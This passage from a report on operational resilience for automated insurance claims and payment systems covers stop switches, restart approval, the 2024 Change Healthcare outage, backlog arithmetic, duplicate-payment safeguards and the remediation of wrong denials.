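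| Restart in steps | Begin with a small share of cases | Begin with approvals and add denials last |

### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it?

Any reviewer or engineer on duty should be able to stop an automatic action without a manager's permission. A false alarm usually does little harm. If a system handles 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day, a three-hour stop delays about 3,750 of them. With capacity for 12,000 a day, the system can clear that backlog in about two days while handling new claims. A person needs to handle urgent cases even during a short stop.

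The switch should be narrow enough that people aren't afraid to use it. In the heel injection example, an employee could stop denials under that one rule without interrupting other automated decisions. The switch also has to work outside the model, for example by removing a refund agent's access to the payment system. Spending limits and the warning measures used in routine testing can trigger a stop when nobody is watching.

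The policy owner and someone who didn't build the fix should both approve any restart. Before they do, they should know what caused the failure, see the corrected system give the right answer on affected cases, and confirm that staff have saved a list of those cases. Neither person's bonus should depend on the length of the queue. If the software comes from a vendor, the contract should let the payer stop it without the vendor's consent and refuse a restart that the vendor wants.

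### The Change Healthcare outage

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth, runs the largest US clearinghouse, a service that passes claims and payments between providers and insurers. It was handling 15 billion transactions a year when criminals encrypted its systems on February 21, 2024. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time told Congress that the company cut its connections to Change's data centers before it knew how the attackers had got in, and that the attack never spread beyond Change.

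The shutdown interrupted claims, payments, insurance checks and prior authorizations across the country. Insurers' own software could still decide claims, but many claims no longer reached it. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024), an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, found that 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said patients had trouble getting care because of delays in processes such as prior authorization.

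Providers went back to paper, typed claims into insurers' websites or moved to other clearinghouses, and Change itself sent work to its competitors. In the hospital survey, 81% called their workarounds somewhat successful and 11% said theirs hadn't worked. Two-thirds found switching clearinghouses difficult or very difficult.

Advance payments kept some providers open after the Change Healthcare hack. CMS advanced more than $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar providers and $717 million to doctors and suppliers (CMS, 2024). It had recovered over 96% by mid-June and closed the program in July. Providers could get up to 30 days of their average Medicare payments, which CMS recovered over the next 90 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' Change Healthcare hack relief funds overpaid most receiving hospitals*.

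That formula matched actual losses poorly. The University of Minnesota's *Examining impact of federal relief program after major healthcare cyberattack* reports that 476 hospitals, or 11% of those studied, received advances. Their Medicare revenue had fallen by an average of 66% over the first six weeks compared with a year earlier. About a third received at least $1 million more than they had lost, and another third received too little. At least 312 hospitals received nothing, although their revenue had suffered more than the median recipient's. Many of these were rural, and a small hospital may not have had staff to spare for an application. A payer that can see whose claims have stopped arriving should contact those providers instead of waiting for them to apply.

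After the cyberattack on its Change Healthcare unit, UnitedHealth Group lent providers $9.03 billion interest-free in 2024, according to its accounts. Providers repaid $4.51 billion that year and $1.68 billion in 2025, so about $2.8 billion was still unpaid almost two years after the attack.

### How long did recovery take?

How long recovery took after the Change Healthcare cyberattack depends on whose recovery is measured. By March 7, 2024, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change could process claims again. On May 1, UnitedHealth CEO Andrew Witty told Congress that medical claims across the health system were flowing at near normal levels and that Change's own payment processing was at about 86% of its pre-attack level. KFF Health News reported in *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) that Change didn't restore its clearinghouse platform until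 November, when some of its other systems were still down.

Small practices had a much worse April than Witty's figures suggest. AMA's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), an informal survey of about 590 people late that month, found that 75% still had trouble submitting claims and 85% still had disrupted payments. Practices in trouble were probably more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for physicians as a whole. But both accounts can be true, because national claim volume recovers when large hospitals find another route, even if thousands of small practices haven't.

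A payer should keep accepting paper claims from each provider until that provider's electronic claims get through. On April 23, Novitas, a Medicare contractor, told providers to stop sending paper claims because Change had restored electronic billing, according to APTA (2024), the physical therapists' association. One respondent to the AMA survey complained of similar instructions even though the practice's platform would "not be online for months".

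Work continues after the system is fully repaired. In AHA's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, 60% of hospitals expected to need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change was fully working. This was largely a forecast, since the survey took place in March 2024, and it was too optimistic for some practices. AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage*, a guide for family doctors updated in June 2026, still lists reconciling claims, delayed payments and repaying loans among practices' problems.

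### What did providers lose?

Much of the missing money was delayed rather than lost. AHA's *Delayed or missing payments increased for hospitals in first quarter* (2024) reports that hospitals' payments fell an estimated 16.5% to 17.9% short of expectations in the first quarter of 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency* reports that, among hospitals that received Medicare advances, Medicare revenue rose above 2023 levels in April and May as delayed claims came through.

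A delay can still ruin a small practice. In an earlier AMA survey, 55% of respondents who answered the question had used personal funds to cover expenses and 31% had been unable to make payroll. Extra staff time and interest on bank loans were permanent costs. There seems to be no reliable total for these losses. *Pa. Providers Say They Lost Billions In Change Health Breach* (Payne, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a proposed class of Pennsylvania providers alleges billions in lost payments, but that amount is not a measurement.

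The outage also caused wrong, or at least unfair, denials. Some insurers kept enforcing filing deadlines while providers had no working way to file claims. In the late April survey, 27% reported denials for missing a deadline. Some practices were still receiving such rejections a year later, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The deadline rule worked as written, so no alarm would have gone off. After any long outage, a payer should suspend its deadline rules for the affected period and search for denials those rules have already produced.

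### How long does a backlog last?

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day and staff can handle 2,000 by hand when the software fails. The backlog grows by 8,000 a day and reaches 40,000 after five days. When the software returns, it has to deal with the new claims as well as the old ones, so only its spare capacity reduces the backlog:

| Capacity after the restart | Backlog cleared per day | Days to clear 40,000 |
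|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a day | 0 | Never |
| 11,000 a day | 1,000 | 40 |
| 12,000 a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| 15,000 a day | 5,000 | 8 |

With a capacity of 12,000 claims a day, a five-day outage therefore affects the insurer for 25 days. Handling more claims by hand during the outage would shorten this. If staff could handle 4,000 a day, the backlog would be 30,000 claims and would take 15 days to clear.

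After urgent cases, the insurer should process the oldest claims first, which keeps the longest wait to about four days. If it instead finishes each day's new claims before working on the backlog, some claims wait about 20 days, close to Medicare's 30-day limit for clean claims.

Reviewers may take longer than the software to clear the backlog. If 12% of claims need human review, the backlog contains 4,800 of these cases. The 18 reviewers in the earlier example can examine only 60 more cases a day than new claims produce, so they would need 80 days to clear them. A team of 21 could finish in 20 days, keeping up with the restored software. The insurer should therefore keep some of its fallback staff on reviews after the restart.

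### Paying only once

A failure in the middle of a payment creates a risk of paying twice. Suppose a shop's system sends an instruction to refund $60 and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the system tries again without checking, the customer may get $120.

The usual protection against paying a refund twice is a unique transaction identifier. The system creates and saves one for each refund before the first attempt, then sends it with every attempt. If the payment processor has already handled that identifier, it returns the original result and moves no money. If a retry carries the same identifier but a different amount, the processor should reject it and a person should find out why the amounts differ.

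The protection against duplicate refunds fails if the system creates a new identifier for every attempt, or if an employee issues the refund by hand without the identifier, so staff need access to the original identifiers. The processor may also delete old identifiers after a while, so after a long outage the shop should compare its unfinished refunds with the processor's list of completed payments before retrying any.

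If a clinic sends one claim electronically and again on paper, each copy may get its own number, so the insurer can't rely on identifiers alone and needs its usual duplicate checks to catch the second copy. Advance payments can also result in double payment. An insurer that advances a clinic $50,000 and later pays the delayed claims in full has paid that $50,000 twice until it recovers the advance.

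### Finding the cases a silent fault affected

The look-back should start from the last point at which the payer has evidence that the system worked, not from the first complaint. If a coded rule was faulty, the payer can use the approval records to find every case decided under that version of the rule. It can then rerun those cases with the corrected rule, fix those with a clear answer and send the rest to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision.

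A faulty model is harder to deal with because its errors may follow no visible pattern. The payer can check a random sample of the model's decisions to decide whether to reopen them all. Suppose a model made 20,000 denials during the suspect period, and 30 of 300 sampled denials turn out to be wrong. That suggests about 2,000 wrong denials in total. Reviewing all 20,000 at $4 each costs $80,000, or $40 for each wrong denial found. If a wrong denial costs $400, as in the earlier examples, a full review is worthwhile whenever more than 1% of the denials are wrong.

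The payer also has to correct anything that relied on the wrong decisions. A wrongly denied claim may not have counted toward a patient's deductible (the amount she pays before coverage starts), so her later bills were too high. The denial may also have gone into the training data for the next model.

### Recovering payments and repairing denials

A wrong payment is relatively easy to reverse. The payer should explain the mistake, allow time to dispute it and offer installments.

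Deducting the debt from future payments is efficient, but it can leave a provider without cash. UnitedHealth was recovering loans rather than mistaken payments, but its case shows the danger. According to Wyden and Warren (2025), the company told Senate staff that it asked for repayment within 45 days, then within five business days, and then moved to deduct the debt from current claims if providers didn't respond. The two senators cite a doctor who proposed a repayment schedule, got no answer and then had money withheld without warning. The company said providers could work out a plan. A payer that caused the problem should agree on a plan with the provider before it deducts anything.

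Payment can correct only some wrong denials. Suppose 800 of the 1,200 heel injection denials were for injections patients had already received. The insurer can pay those claims, but it has to find out who bore the cost. If the patient paid the clinic, the clinic needs to refund her.

The other 400 were requests for approval before treatment. Some of those patients may have paid for the injection themselves, some may have recovered, and some may have given up and still be in pain. An approval letter months later is little use to someone who has stopped seeing the doctor. The insurer can't undo some of the harm, but it should contact both patient and doctor, offer a prompt new appointment if the patient still needs treatment, and pay for any extra care that the delay made necessary.

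None of these people should have to appeal. Patients may have believed the denial letter, and those who gave up are the least likely to fill in a form. UMR's settlement fund, for example, paid patients without requiring proof of what they had spent. If records can't identify everyone affected, the payer can publish a notice and accept claims, but only in addition to its own search. Corrections can take years, as they did with MiDAS, so the payer should give each case an owner and a deadline.

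### Drills, skills and suppliers

An insurer's written estimate that staff can process 2,000 claims a day during an outage is only a guess until they have tried it. At 70 claims per person a day, the work requires 29 people. If the insurer has only 18, and they manage 50 each because they are out of practice, the real capacity is 900 a day. A five-day outage then leaves 45,500 claims waiting, which take about 23 days to clear.

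Reviewers who see only the exceptions are likely to lose their skill at routine cases. They may become very good at disputed spinal injections and forget how to process an ordinary office visit, and new employees may never learn how. One remedy is to have every reviewer decide some routine cases each month without seeing the software's answer. The random samples used for testing can supply these cases.

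In a useful drill, the payer turns off the automation for a few hours on real cases, with urgent ones protected, and measures how many cases staff finish and how many they get right. It should also practice using the stop switch at night, retrying an interrupted payment and listing the cases decided under one rule. The payer should test its backups too. Nebraska's lawsuit alleges that Change had not isolated its backups from its main system, so the attacker could disable both.

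Relying on one model supplier creates a similar weakness. The supplier may have an outage, withdraw a model or change how the model behaves. A second model from the same company or in the same data center may fail at the same time.

A backup supplier is useful only if the payer has prepared for the switch. Among respondents to an AMA survey who hadn't changed clearinghouses, 54% cited the time it would take, 32% said their practice's software didn't support a change, and 36% cited incompatible systems or exclusive contracts. One practice that did switch reported 9,000 denials. A payer should connect the backup model in advance, test it on live cases without acting on its decisions, and give it its own confidence thresholds.

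The simplest fallback uses fixed rules instead of a model to pay small, clear claims from known providers, and holds everything else for a person. It handles fewer cases than a second model would, but it costs little to maintain and still works when every model supplier is down.
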